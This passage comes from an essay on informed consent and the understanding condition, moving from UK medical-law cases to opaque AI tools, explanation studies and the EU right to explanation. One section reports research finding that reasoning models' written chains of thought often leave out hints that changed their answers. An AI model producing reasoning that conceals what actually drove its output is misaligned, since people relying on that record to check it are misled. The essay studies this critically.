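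The judges' main argument against the professional standard was that doctors are experts on how likely an injury is, but their training doesn't tell them how much risk a patient should be willing to run. Some doctors say more than others because their attitudes to patients differ, and under that standard courts could accept these differences as if they were disagreements about medicine. Lady Hale added that McLellan's dislike of caesareans did not look like a purely medical judgement. A woman may value a natural birth enough to accept its dangers, or she may prefer to give it up to avoid them.

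Much of the case depended on how the risk was described. The Scottish courts had asked how Montgomery would have reacted to a tiny risk of grave injury to her baby, such as the risk of nerve damage, which was about 1 in 500. The Supreme Court asked how she would have reacted to the risk of shoulder dystocia itself, which was far larger and could be terrible for her as well. Staff may have to push the baby's head back inside for an emergency caesarean or cut through the joint at the front of the mother's pelvis. Both descriptions are accurate, but a patient who heard only the first might reasonably not worry.

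McLellan's own evidence helped to decide the case. She had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean if told of the risk. A doctor who withholds information because it would change patients' minds can hardly argue that it doesn't matter to them. The court said that a doctor who prefers one treatment should explain why and leave the choice to the patient. She may withhold information if she reasonably thinks it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not because the patient might make what she considers a bad choice.

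The judges considered several objections. Some patients would rather trust their doctor than hear about everything that might go wrong, and the court replied that they can decline the discussion. Its reply about short appointments was less convincing, because it guessed that health services in other countries with a similar rule had "presumably adjusted". It also accepted that the results of lawsuits might become harder to predict, but thought the rule was still justified.

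Even the new duty does not guarantee understanding. The court said that doctors should aim for it through a conversation, and that "bombarding" a patient with technical details or routinely demanding a signature is not enough. But the law requires only reasonable care, so a doctor can comply by explaining everything clearly to a patient who nods but misunderstands. She can also comply by respecting the wishes of a patient who says he would rather not know. That patient fails the understanding condition unless he knows at least roughly what he has left to the doctor, but his consent can be legally valid even if he fails it.

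### Who chooses the alternatives

In 2023 the court had to decide which alternatives a doctor must mention. Mr McCulloch, who was 39, had been in hospital with chest pains. His cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, did not suggest anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. The day after he went home, he had a cardiac arrest and died. His family argued that she should have told him the drugs were an option, and that he would have taken them and lived.

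The claimants lost in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), where the UK Supreme Court held that the professional standard still determines which alternatives are reasonable. In the judges' example, a doctor starts with ten possible treatments and rules out six, with the support of a responsible body of medical opinion. She must discuss the other four with the patient, along with no treatment if that is a reasonable option, but she need not mention the six.

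This limit is usually sensible, because few patients would benefit from a list of treatments that their doctor thinks are wrong for them. But some doctors would have prescribed the drugs to Mr McCulloch, and he had no way of knowing that. Even a patient who fully understands the options she is given is still trusting her doctor's judgment about which ones to mention.

### Nobody can understand everything

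O'Neill argued in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) that hospitals cannot obtain complete consent by telling patients as much as possible, because any description of a treatment, however long, leaves something out.

O'Neill's example comes from Alder Hey, an English hospital, where some parents who had agreed to the removal of tissue objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. She says the parents were right as a point of logic, though a lawyer might have thought the form covered organs because they are made of tissue. A better form would have mentioned organs. It could also have listed which ones, how long the hospital would keep them, who would study them and why, and there would still have been more to add.

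Each addition also makes the form harder to take in. O'Neill wrote in 2001 that even people with scientific training cannot cope with the quantity of medical information and the way it is organised. She did not blame the public's ignorance or scientists' poor explanations, and she doubted that more fine print would help. Illness makes the problem worse, because patients are often weak and frightened when they have to decide.

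Her remedy follows from her view of what consent is for. She thinks it matters because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient, and this does not require the patient to know everything. The doctor should start with a limited amount of accurate and relevant information, and make it easy to get more through leaflets, fact sheets and discussion. One patient may stop after the first page while another reads everything and comes back with questions. Either can check that she isn't being deceived, and each decides for herself when she has heard enough. (O'Neill combines this with a right to withdraw consent where that is possible, as a check against coercion.)

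The remedy is attractive because it lets patients choose how much information they get. In a discussion of the paper, O'Neill said it would be wrong to make people deal with a form as complicated as a mortgage application at a difficult time in their lives. But Montgomery's case shows a danger in relying on patients to ask for more. She didn't know that shoulder dystocia existed, so she could hardly have asked for the leaflet about it or suspected that a layer of information was missing.

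O'Neill can reply that the first layer has to be relevant as well as accurate, and that an account of the birth without its main danger was neither a fair summary nor a safe place to stop. The legal test of a material risk is a good way to define "relevant" here. The first layer should cover the risks that a reasonable patient would care about and those that this patient is known to care about, and everything else can wait until she asks.

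### Consent as the lifting of a ban

O'Neill later developed these ideas with Neil Manson in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (Manson and O'Neill, 2007), which describes consent as a communication that waives particular rights, prohibitions or obligations in a controlled way. For example, a surgeon normally has a duty not to cut people open. When a patient consents to the removal of her appendix, she waives that duty for this surgeon and this operation only, so he may not also take out her gallbladder.

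On this account, consent also changes what other people may do. *Advance research directives*, which draws on the same idea, points out that a third party who might otherwise have had to stop the doctor no longer has an obligation or a right to do so. A nurse who sees a surgeon cutting into a patient can hand the surgeon the next instrument because the patient has given permission.

On the waiver account, a patient needs to understand which protection she is setting aside, for whom and for how long. If she agrees to an AI note-taker, she gives up part of her claim to confidentiality, so knowing who will receive the recording matters more than knowing the size of the model that transcribes it. Because consent is a communication, the information must also be intelligible to her and relevant to her decision. Even a technically flawless leaflet doesn't inform her if it is in a language she can't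 read.

Critics have attacked the purpose O'Neill gives to consent. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts her case against the usual appeal to autonomy but finds her own solution inadequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011) attributes to Manson and O'Neill, among others, the idea that consent exists to prevent abuses such as deceit and coercion, and sets out a more specific objection to it. Suppose a doctor gives an excellent explanation that has worked with many similar patients, then notices that this patient has misunderstood it. Nobody has deceived or coerced him. Most people would still say the doctor ought to correct the mistake, and preventing abuse doesn't seem to explain why.

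Manson and O'Neill have a partial answer. If a doctor knows that the patient hasn't understood her, she knows that the communication has failed, so she can't treat his "yes" as a waiver of something he didn't realise he was waiving. That covers mistakes about what the doctor will do. It is less clear that it covers a patient who knows exactly what the surgeon will do but greatly overestimates how much the operation will help. One can also ask why the patient should be the one who can lift the ban. The natural answer is that it is his body and his decision, which sounds a lot like the respect for autonomy that O'Neill hoped to do without.

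### Permission can be valid when trust is careless

Philosophers disagree about whether consent requires understanding at all. *Waiver or Understanding*, a University of Oxford seminar talk, argues that a patient can give valid consent without understanding the standard disclosure. One case that points this way is a patient who could follow her doctor's simple explanation but doesn't bother to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about blaming the doctor for her uninformed choice. In much of life, what matters is that people had a fair opportunity to choose well.

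Tom Dougherty takes the opposite view. As *Contentment is not consent* explains, he thinks valid consent requires a person to understand the relevant information, including the risks, benefits and alternatives. He imagines a patient and a medic who share no language. Even if they smile and gesture with goodwill, he says, valid consent between them is impossible, and any treatment needs some other justification, such as the patient's interests.

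It seems reasonable to hold the careless patient to her "yes", because she could have understood and chose not to make the effort. The patient without a common language never had that chance, so it seems reasonable to deny that this patient has consented.

The careless patient's trust is not well placed, though, because she doesn't understand what the surgeon proposes to do. Her signature may protect him from a complaint, since he did his part, but whether he has permission is a separate question from whether she has judged sensibly. Hospitals naturally pay more attention to permission, because they could be sued for acting without it.

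### Ask the patient to say it back

The most direct way to find out whether someone has understood a proposal is to ask her to explain it. Doctors often call this "teach-back". After describing the proposal, the doctor asks the patient to say in her own words what is going to happen, what the main risk is, and what she could choose instead. If part of the answer is wrong, the doctor explains that part again, preferably in different words, and asks again.

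The usual alternatives are much weaker. People say yes to "Do you understand?" because they are embarrassed, want to go home, or sincerely think they have understood. In the Montgomery case, one of the claimant's own expert witnesses was willing to accept a rather vague reassurance about the birth, provided the doctor then asked, "Are you happy with that decision?" But Montgomery could have been happy with the decision without knowing that her baby's shoulders might get stuck.

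If McLellan had planned to ask the patient to name the main risk and the alternative, she would first have had to tell her what they were. That may be the method's greatest advantage. The questions are awkward for a doctor who has left something out, and they make it harder to mistake a calm patient for an informed one.

Restating also has limits. A patient can repeat "there's a risk of infection" without knowing what an infection would be like, so it helps to ask something she can't answer by repeating, such as what she would do if the wound turned red on a Sunday. If the doctor left out the most important risk, even a perfect summary will leave it out too, and both of them will feel reassured. A patient who answers correctly today may also not remember the answer next month, although she may have understood well enough when she made her decision.

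A patient who gives a wrong answer may still be able to understand, but need an interpreter, a quieter room or another day to think. If she still can't follow a simple explanation with that help, the doctor may have to consider whether she has the capacity to decide. If a patient has clearly said that she doesn't want to discuss the risks, quizzing her about them would make her have the discussion she declined. The doctor can instead ask what she thinks she is leaving to the doctor.

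### A script for an AI note-taker

Imagine a clinic that uses software to record appointments. The recording goes to an outside company, whose system drafts a note for the doctor to check. The company deletes the recording after 30 days and doesn't use it for training. (A clinic would have to confirm all of this with the company before it told anyone.)

The doctor might begin like this: "I'd like to use a program that records us and writes a first draft of my notes. The recording goes to a company outside the clinic, which keeps it for 30 days and then deletes it. I'll check the draft, but the program can get things wrong and I could miss a mistake. If you'd rather I didn't use it, I'll type the notes myself and you'll get the same care. This leaflet has more detail if you want it."

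She should then make clear that she is testing her own explanation, not the patient's intelligence. She could say, "I don't always explain this well. Could you tell me what will happen to what you say today, what might go wrong, and what we'll do if you don't want it?"

Suppose the patient answers, "It types up what I say, and it all stays on your computer. It might spell something wrong. Or you could type it yourself." She understands the alternative. But she is wrong about where her words will go, so she doesn't know what protection she is giving up, and she thinks any mistake would be trivial.

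The doctor could reply, "You're right that I can type it myself. But the recording goes to the company, which keeps it for 30 days. And the mistakes can be more serious than spelling. The program might write that you still take a tablet you've stopped taking, and another doctor might believe it. So where does the recording go, and what sort of mistake should we look out for?"

This time the patient says that the company will have the recording for a month and somebody could give her the wrong medicine because of a bad note. Then she mentions that her sister-in-law works for the company, and that she herself came to talk about her marriage. This patient needs to know which of the company's staff can listen to recordings, though most patients wouldn't. A doctor who can't tell her should leave the recorder off and type.

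## Decide what can be understood of an AI system that cannot be inspected

The doctor with the AI note-taker can tell her patient where the recording goes and how long the company keeps it. If the draft note lists a tablet the patient stopped taking in March, she can correct it. But if the patient asks why the program listed it, the doctor can't answer, and the engineers who built the program may not be able to either.

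People call a system like this opaque, or a black box. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use the sociologist Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity that comes from secrecy, from the user's lack of technical knowledge, and from the size and character of machine learning itself. These have different remedies, so it's worth finding out which one a person faces.

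### Secrecy, expertise and size

The man with the odd mole, whose clinic used software to put him in a twelve-week queue, may be unable to find out how it scored his photograph because the company that sells it won't say. This secrecy is a choice, so it can be reversed. The company could publish its method, or a court could order it to show the method to an expert in confidence. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, gives the example of COMPAS, a program that scores American prisoners on how likely they are to reoffend. Its owner treats the calculation as a trade secret, and some defendants have been unable to question the program as they could a human witness.

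Even if the company published everything, the man probably couldn't understand it. This kind of opacity depends on who is looking. *Grounds for trust* (2019) defines a process as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if she can't reach and survey all the steps that justify its result. A course in statistics or a friend who is an engineer would help him.

But even the engineer may be unable to explain an output. In older programs, people wrote the rules, so anybody with the code and enough patience could work out why an input led to an output. In machine learning, people supply the data, and the computer derives the rules from it and revises them as more data arrives. Thousands of features may each affect the result slightly. The engineer can read every number in the model without finding anything she would call a reason. Durán and Jongsma ask us to imagine stopping such an algorithm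 halfway through a run. Nobody could explain its state, say how it got there, or predict what it would do next. Neither disclosure nor education removes this kind of opacity.

A company can use its model's opacity to avoid disclosing other information. It may be true that nobody can explain the model's inner workings, but that doesn't excuse the company from saying whom it tested the model on or how often the model was wrong. Walmsley distinguishes "functional" transparency, about a system's inner workings, from "outward" transparency, about its dealings with its developers, users and the media. He thinks outward transparency may be quite easy to achieve, whereas functional transparency often isn't.

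The understanding condition requires less than functional transparency, because the man in the queue only has to understand the proposal. He can know that a score decides his place, and how often people with dangerous moles end up at the back, without following the calculation. The mechanism matters when it would change his mind. If his score is low partly because people from his postcode tend to miss appointments, he would want to know, and he might well object. The practical problem is whether anyone can discover such facts about a system they can't inspect.

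### Reasons to believe an output nobody can explain

Durán and Jongsma start from the premise that a doctor shouldn't give a treatment unless she has good reason to think it will help, so she needs a reason to believe a system's output before she acts on it. Many people think transparency would supply that reason, usually through a second program that shows which features led to the output. For a skin cancer classifier, these might be the size, shape and colour of the mole.

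They object that the second program is an algorithm too. It produces an attractive heatmap, but the doctor has no more insight into how it made the heatmap than into how the classifier made the diagnosis. It may have ignored variables that mattered. She could ask for a third program to explain the second, but she would have the same problem again.

They therefore look for the reason outside the system. Under their view, computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable process, one whose results are trustworthy most of the time. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can say how it arrived at the number.

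Somebody has to show that dose-AI is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, check that a result isn't an artefact of some simplification in the model, and look at where similar systems have succeeded and failed. Experts can also judge the results, which matters a great deal in medicine because a system may not be equally reliable everywhere. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen.

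*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory from computer simulations to many more kinds of scientific algorithm, particularly machine learning. Durán calls the theory "externalist" because the justification doesn't depend on what anyone can show about the algorithm's inner workings.

The argument against transparency is weaker than it seems, because if a doctor can believe a classifier that has passed outside tests, she can believe a heatmap on the same grounds. Researchers could cover the part of the mole that the heatmap highlights, run the classifier again, and see whether the diagnosis changes. A heatmap that passed many such tests would deserve some trust, even if nobody could follow the program that drew it. Durán and Jongsma also aren't quite consistent about transparency. They say in their abstract that computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but later they call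 it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a reply in the same journal, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) noted the inconsistency and asked them to explain it.

The positive half of the argument is stronger. Véliz and colleagues themselves point out that people used aspirin long before anyone understood it. But they add that many algorithms, unlike aspirin, change how they work as they take in new data. They also note that people decide how an algorithm works, whereas how aspirin works is a fact of nature, so we can ask an algorithm's makers why they didn't build it differently.

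### Believing a diagnosis and treating a patient

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Durán and Jongsma say that justifying a belief isn't enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable system reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the output, but it doesn't settle what they should do.

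Véliz and colleagues credit them with this point and give a similar example of a doctor who is justified in believing that a patient has cancer but not yet in giving chemotherapy. But they doubt that belief and decision are always so easy to separate. A system that only diagnoses may contain a view about which bodies count as normal, and one that recommends chemotherapy may contain judgements about how much pain is worth bearing for an extra year of life. If nobody can inspect the system, the doctor and patient can't tell whose judgements these are, and the patient may accept a trade-off he would have rejected if he had known about it.

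Durán and Jongsma had already discussed a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering than about living longer, faced with a system that ranks treatments by survival. They said the problem is a lack of choice, not opacity. The system should show several suitable treatments, somebody should add the risks and side effects, and the doctor should discuss them with the patient.

Disclosing the value judgement behind a system's ranking works well when the developer chose the criterion. Any patient can understand "This list puts the treatments that add most years at the top", and the developer can write it without inspecting the model. Disclosure works less well when the system has learned a preference from its data. If a model was trained on the decisions of oncologists who rarely offered palliative care to people under fifty, its list may rank that care low for such patients even though nobody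 decided that it should, and the developer may not know there is a value judgement to disclose.

In their reply, Véliz and colleagues also argue that an algorithm's lessons can go out of date. They imagine a district with a toxic factory, where an algorithm correctly learns to treat doubtful scans as signs of serious cancer. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm may go on overdiagnosing people from that district. Surgeons would then remove tumours that would never have done any harm, the patients would be grateful, and nothing in the hospital's records would look like an error. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials could reveal the overtreatment. That may be too strong, since someone who went looking might also notice that the district's rate of severe diagnoses hadn't fallen.

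Both papers are mainly about what a doctor may believe and do. However good her grounds for relying on dose-AI, her patient doesn't understand them until she explains them. She has to tell him that a program calculated the dose, that nobody can trace how, that it has done well on patients like him, and that she has checked the number against what she would expect. He can understand that much, and it meets the understanding condition for the dose. If a recommendation might hide a trade-off he cares about, this kind of explanation is enough only if somebody has looked for one.

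### Experts who can't explain themselves either

Most people can't follow an oncologist's reasoning any better than a computer's. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks opaque AI should be compared to a human expert, whereas debates about transparency usually ask whether AI should have to explain itself as well as an ordinary person does. Nobody expects a specialist's explanation to make full sense to someone without her training. People leave their homes because a meteorologist has forecast a hurricane, and they are right to, even though they couldn't assess the evidence themselves.

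Ross builds on the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 argument that a layperson can have good reasons to believe an expert even if he hasn't done the expert's research, couldn't do it, and couldn't judge the evidence. She turns this into three conditions for using an opaque system where it might do serious harm. First, neither people nor transparent models must have already done the task on the scale the system would work at. Second, it must be impractical for any transparent model to do it. Third, the people in charge must be unable to explain the system in the time available, not just unwilling to spend the money.

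These conditions are stricter than they look, and Ross says they would rule out many systems already in use. Mere secrecy does not meet the last condition. The condition about transparent models may be the hardest to meet. Ross discusses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who thinks a model that people can read might find the same useful patterns in data as a black box. Rudin wrote in 2019 that she had yet to come across a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box. Ross is less sure that readable models will always perform as well, but she agrees that one that does might be ethically preferable.

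One objection is that an oncologist is opaque to her patients but not to other oncologists, who can read her notes, ask her what she was thinking, and tell her she is wrong. Nobody can check a large model in this way. Ross answers that patients trust doctors because institutions check their expertise through training, licences and board certification, not because they have faith in the doctor's goodness. She thinks institutions could check an AI system too. Her answer is partly right, since examiners do test doctors partly on whether they get the right answer. But they also test the reasoning, which helps them catch candidates who were right by luck. To make up for the lack of that check, an AI system would need much more testing, done by people other than its developer.

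Ross writes that trust can replace understanding as grounds for belief, by which she means understanding of the expert's reasoning. A woman can understand what her surgeon proposes to do without knowing why he favours one kind of knee replacement. Ross's argument is therefore compatible with the understanding condition. Whether a particular use of AI meets the condition depends on whether anybody has explained the proposal to the person who has to accept it.

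### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Researchers have long hoped that explanations would make people trust AI more. In *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, Peters and Visser (2023) report mixed evidence that they do, and argue that this is the wrong goal because a good explanation of a wrong answer ought to make people trust it less. When researchers discuss explanations in general terms, they tend to describe them as a way to gain trust and pay less attention to their role in exposing wrong outputs.

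Measuring that job requires knowing which answers are wrong and counting how often people accept them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with 125 people who had finished high school. Each saw eight problems in maths, physics or chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with an AI system's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem, roughly like a patient hearing a diagnosis. They earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly.

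Each person was in one of five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer, and the other four also saw, respectively, the model's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments both for and against it. The paper reports precision and recall, and because half of the answers were right, how often each group accepted right and wrong answers can be calculated from these figures.

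| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. A worried patient most needs to avoid accepting wrong answers, and people given arguments on both sides accepted the fewest, though they still accepted nearly half of them.

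The summary of Palod and colleagues' paper slightly overstates its results. They write that only the two-sided explanations really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the group that saw the full reasoning judged just as many answers correctly, about 60 per cent, because it accepted more of the right ones. They also claim that explanations increased "false trust" compared with no explanation. But they measure false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and that share was highest in the group with no explanation. With 25 people in each group, a gap of a few points could easily be due to chance.

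*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with advice that drew on more than one kind of data. Adding a plain-language explanation raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. It made no measurable difference to how often people overrode wrong advice, which was 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one. People did better overall with explanations, but there was no sign that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. If a system is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their scores, whether or not it helps them judge the advice.

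Explanations sometimes help people catch errors, but in the first of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), they made people more confident without making them more accurate. Twenty-seven people tried to work out the missing panels in visual patterns. They got 37.0 per cent right alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI system's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation.

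The second experiment gave 100 people similar puzzles, with an AI system that was right six times out of ten. Any help from the system roughly doubled their scores, and no kind of explanation clearly improved on the answer alone. When the system was wrong, people who saw a written explanation found the right answer 16.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for people who saw the system's probability for each option. The differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

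The third experiment used logic questions from the American law school entrance test, with 80 people and again a system that was right 60 per cent of the time. Written explanations from the model helped a lot. People who saw them scored 72.5 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent for people who saw only the answer. They were the only group to score higher than the system, and did better even than people who read explanations by human experts. They corrected 47.5 per cent of the system's mistakes, compared with 27.5 per cent for people who saw only the answer, but still missed more than half.

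A likely reason for the difference is that a reader can check an explanation of a logic question. The premises are on the page, so she can see for herself whether the conclusion follows. But Cohen and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 to explain the logic questions, so perhaps ChatGPT-5's explanations were just better. An experiment that used the same model for both tasks could separate these two possible causes.

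If checking is what matters, explanations will least help the people who need them most. The man with the mole can read that its border is regular and its colour even, but he doesn't know what an irregular border looks like. He could follow a link to a dermatology site and compare pictures. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), some studies found that explanations with links to sources reduce overreliance, meaning people accept fewer wrong outputs that a check would have exposed. The same studies found that few people look at the sources.

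### Reading the model's own reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This text can provide the record that opaque systems otherwise lack of how an answer came about, but only if it includes what actually drove the answer.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Both models are old now, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current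 ones. The experiment still shows that reasoning can be fluent, sensible and relevant while leaving out something that changed the answer.

A user who reads the reasoning can't easily run this test, because she sees only one version of the question. She often doesn't see the original reasoning either. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries of it.

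If she did get the full text, she would find it hard to follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared people's reactions to four kinds of reasoning. People found DeepSeek R1's raw text the most mentally demanding and frustrating. Summaries and explanations written afterwards did better, and people found it easiest to follow step-by-step solutions generated by an ordinary algorithm, which were correct by design. The participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), who had to find errors in such texts, complained that they were long and repetitive and jumped about. Some opened a browser to check the facts. One wanted a tool to flag possible errors in the steps, which would mean relying on another program.

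Readers also miss mistakes in a model's reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people reasoning that contained errors and asked how far they agreed with it and trusted the model. People who failed to spot an error often still reported high trust. They seemed to trust the model when they agreed with its verdict, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Someone who already thinks her mole is harmless will probably find the reasoning for that conclusion convincing.

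The people in Palod and colleagues' experiment were more sceptical in one respect. They rated the model's full reasoning and the summaries of it as the least helpful materials for understanding how the model had reached its answer, even though only these materials could be a record of that process.

An AI system's written reasoning is best treated as a set of leads to check. Suppose the system's reason for calling a drug safe is that the patient has no kidney disease. If the doctor checks and finds that the patient does have kidney disease, she has caught a mistake that the answer alone would have hidden. If she finds nothing wrong, she has learned much less.

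### Tools for looking inside

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model is responding to by means other than reading what it writes. They examine the model itself, or how its output changes with its input. In a well-known demonstration from 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves were standing in snow and the huskies weren't. Their tool, LIME, showed that the snow was the part of a picture that had counted most towards the classifier's answer.

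This is useful to a developer, who can collect photographs of wolves on grass and retrain the classifier. A hospital's experts could use the same kind of tool to check whether a skin classifier is responding to the mole or to the ruler a dermatologist placed next to it.

A user gets less from a heatmap. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the system did no better than people who saw only its answer. A heatmap shows which parts mattered to the system, but judging whether they should have mattered takes the expertise the user lacked in the first place. Snow is an unusually easy case because everyone knows that being in the snow doesn't change whether an animal is a dog.

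Most users will therefore learn about interpretability research secondhand, through statements such as "our engineers checked that the system does not use your postcode". Such a statement can be valuable because it describes the proposal in terms a patient can use. But to her it is the company's claim, and she needs reasons other than the heatmap to believe it.

### When an honest explanation fails

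Better explanations might solve some of these problems, but Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that one limit will remain however much explanations improve. They use a small mathematical model to show that an explanation can fail even if both parties are honest and rational, want it to succeed, communicate perfectly, and share enough knowledge.

They treat a person's knowledge as a network of linked concepts. To explain a new concept, the explainer has to find one that the listener already has and build a path from it to the new one. But neither of them knows in advance which concepts they share, so the explainer has to try them one at a time. If the explainer has *N* concepts and shares *K* of them with the listener, the expected number of tries is

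*N* / (*K* + 1).

An explainer with 300 concepts, 10 of them shared with the listener, needs about 27 tries on average. With 50 shared she needs about 6, and with one she needs about 150. The formula also means that an explainer who knows more takes longer if *K* stays the same, because she has more ways to begin and most of them start from something the listener has never heard of.

Every try takes time, and a failure suggests that the next try is less likely to work. Suppose the two of them start out thinking that every possible amount of common ground is equally likely. The chance that the first try works is then one half. If it fails, they should suspect that they have less in common, and the chance for the second try falls to a third. At some point another try isn't worth the time and it is rational to stop, even if there is a shared concept to find. People who are confident that they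 have common ground will keep trying for longer, so they succeed more often when they do have it.

Truong and colleagues describe an engineer explaining a diagnostic system to a doctor. The system is a "random forest", which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. The doctor would understand it quickly if the engineer compared it to getting a second opinion, but the engineer starts with the mathematics, and the appointment ends.

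The paper notes that its model makes explanation too easy in some ways. It assumes that the explainer can go straight from any concept to any other, and that the listener will accept a path of any length. But the model also makes explanation too hard in one way, because its explainer picks concepts more or less blindly. Good teachers ask what the student already knows, and a chatbot can do that too. The model therefore shows that explanations between ideal parties can fail, but not how often real ones must.

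The model is also about explaining one difficult concept, which the understanding condition doesn't usually require. "The recording goes to a company, which keeps it for 30 days" is only a step or two from things every patient knows. The engineer who can't explain a random forest before the appointment ends can probably still explain what the hospital will do with its output.

Truong and colleagues have reservations about trust as a substitute for understanding, because somebody who accepts a result on trust can't adapt it to a new situation or pass it on properly. They also worry that people will come to trust a language model's easy but spurious explanations and then ask for fewer explanations. They suggest that AI systems should earn a reputation in one domain at a time, as calculators did, through a record that others can verify.

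### Records of cases like one's own

The great advantage of a performance record over an explanation is that people can understand it without understanding the system. Walmsley gives the example of COMPAS, whose owner kept the calculation secret. Outsiders could still compare the program's scores with what people went on to do. Julia Angwin and colleagues found that among people who did not reoffend, black Americans were almost twice as likely as white Americans to have been labelled higher risk. Another study found that the program did not predict significantly better than untrained people. A defendant can understand both findings in a minute, and they would matter more to him than the formula.

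They also show why one overall figure isn't enough. A program can have a respectable average while it makes a particular kind of mistake mostly about a particular kind of person. The man with the mole should ask whether the system has a record with skin like his, and with photographs taken on a phone in a bathroom, since its developers may have tested it on pictures from a dermatologist's camera. If nobody has tried it on cases like his, then he knows very little about how it will do, however good its results are elsewhere. (How good a record has to be before he relies on it is a separate matter, which depends on what a mistake would cost him.)

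A record also has to measure the right thing. In the district with the closed factory, needless operations would have counted as successes. The record also has to come from the system in front of him. If the company replaced the model last month and kept the name, the old results are from a different system.

Even a perfect record shows only how often the software is wrong about people like him, not whether it is wrong about *him* or what he could say to change the result. A person who has just lost something because of a score usually wants to know these last two things most.

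### What an Austrian credit score had to explain

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years about whether "the logic involved" meant the formula, a general description of it, or something in between.

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice answered this question in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer wanted to know why, and Dun & Bradstreet objected that explaining would reveal its trade secrets.

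The court held that the law gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company has to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because an ordinary person couldn't understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in their personal data would have changed the result. If the company thinks the information would expose a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't give trade secrets automatic priority over the right to an explanation.

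This fits the kinds of opacity rather well. The court treated secrecy as a problem that could be fixed, and the customer's lack of expertise as the company's responsibility. Its suggestion about different data works even for models that nobody can follow. The company can, for example, enter a higher income and run the model again to see whether the score changes.

An explanation like this can be true and still mislead. Suppose either a higher income or an address two streets away would have changed the decision, but the company mentions only the income. To prevent this, the company needs to test many changes, and somebody needs to check that it hasn't left out the ones that reflect badly on it. A customer who follows the advice may also find that the company has since changed the model.

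The right also comes late, because it helps people understand a decision that has already gone against them, whereas O'Neill's sentence is about people who understand a proposal before they accept it. A company could close much of that gap by publishing a few worked examples in advance. Walmsley considers the chance to challenge a result the best substitute when nobody can explain how a system works, and a preamble to the same regulation mentions explanation and challenge together. The two belong together because an explanation can show people what to challenge. If the clinic tells the man with the mole that he would have been seen within two weeks had he ticked "it has grown", he still won't know how the software works, but he can ring the clinic and say that the mole has in fact grown.

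## Make sure the person can refuse and withdraw

Suppose the man with the mole rings the clinic to say that the mole has grown and to ask for a doctor to look at his photograph instead of the software. The receptionist explains that every photograph goes through the software and that he is free to go elsewhere. The nearest other clinic is private and charges more than he earns in a week. He now understands the proposal better than most of the other patients do, but he has little practical ability to refuse it.

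### Four questions about saying no

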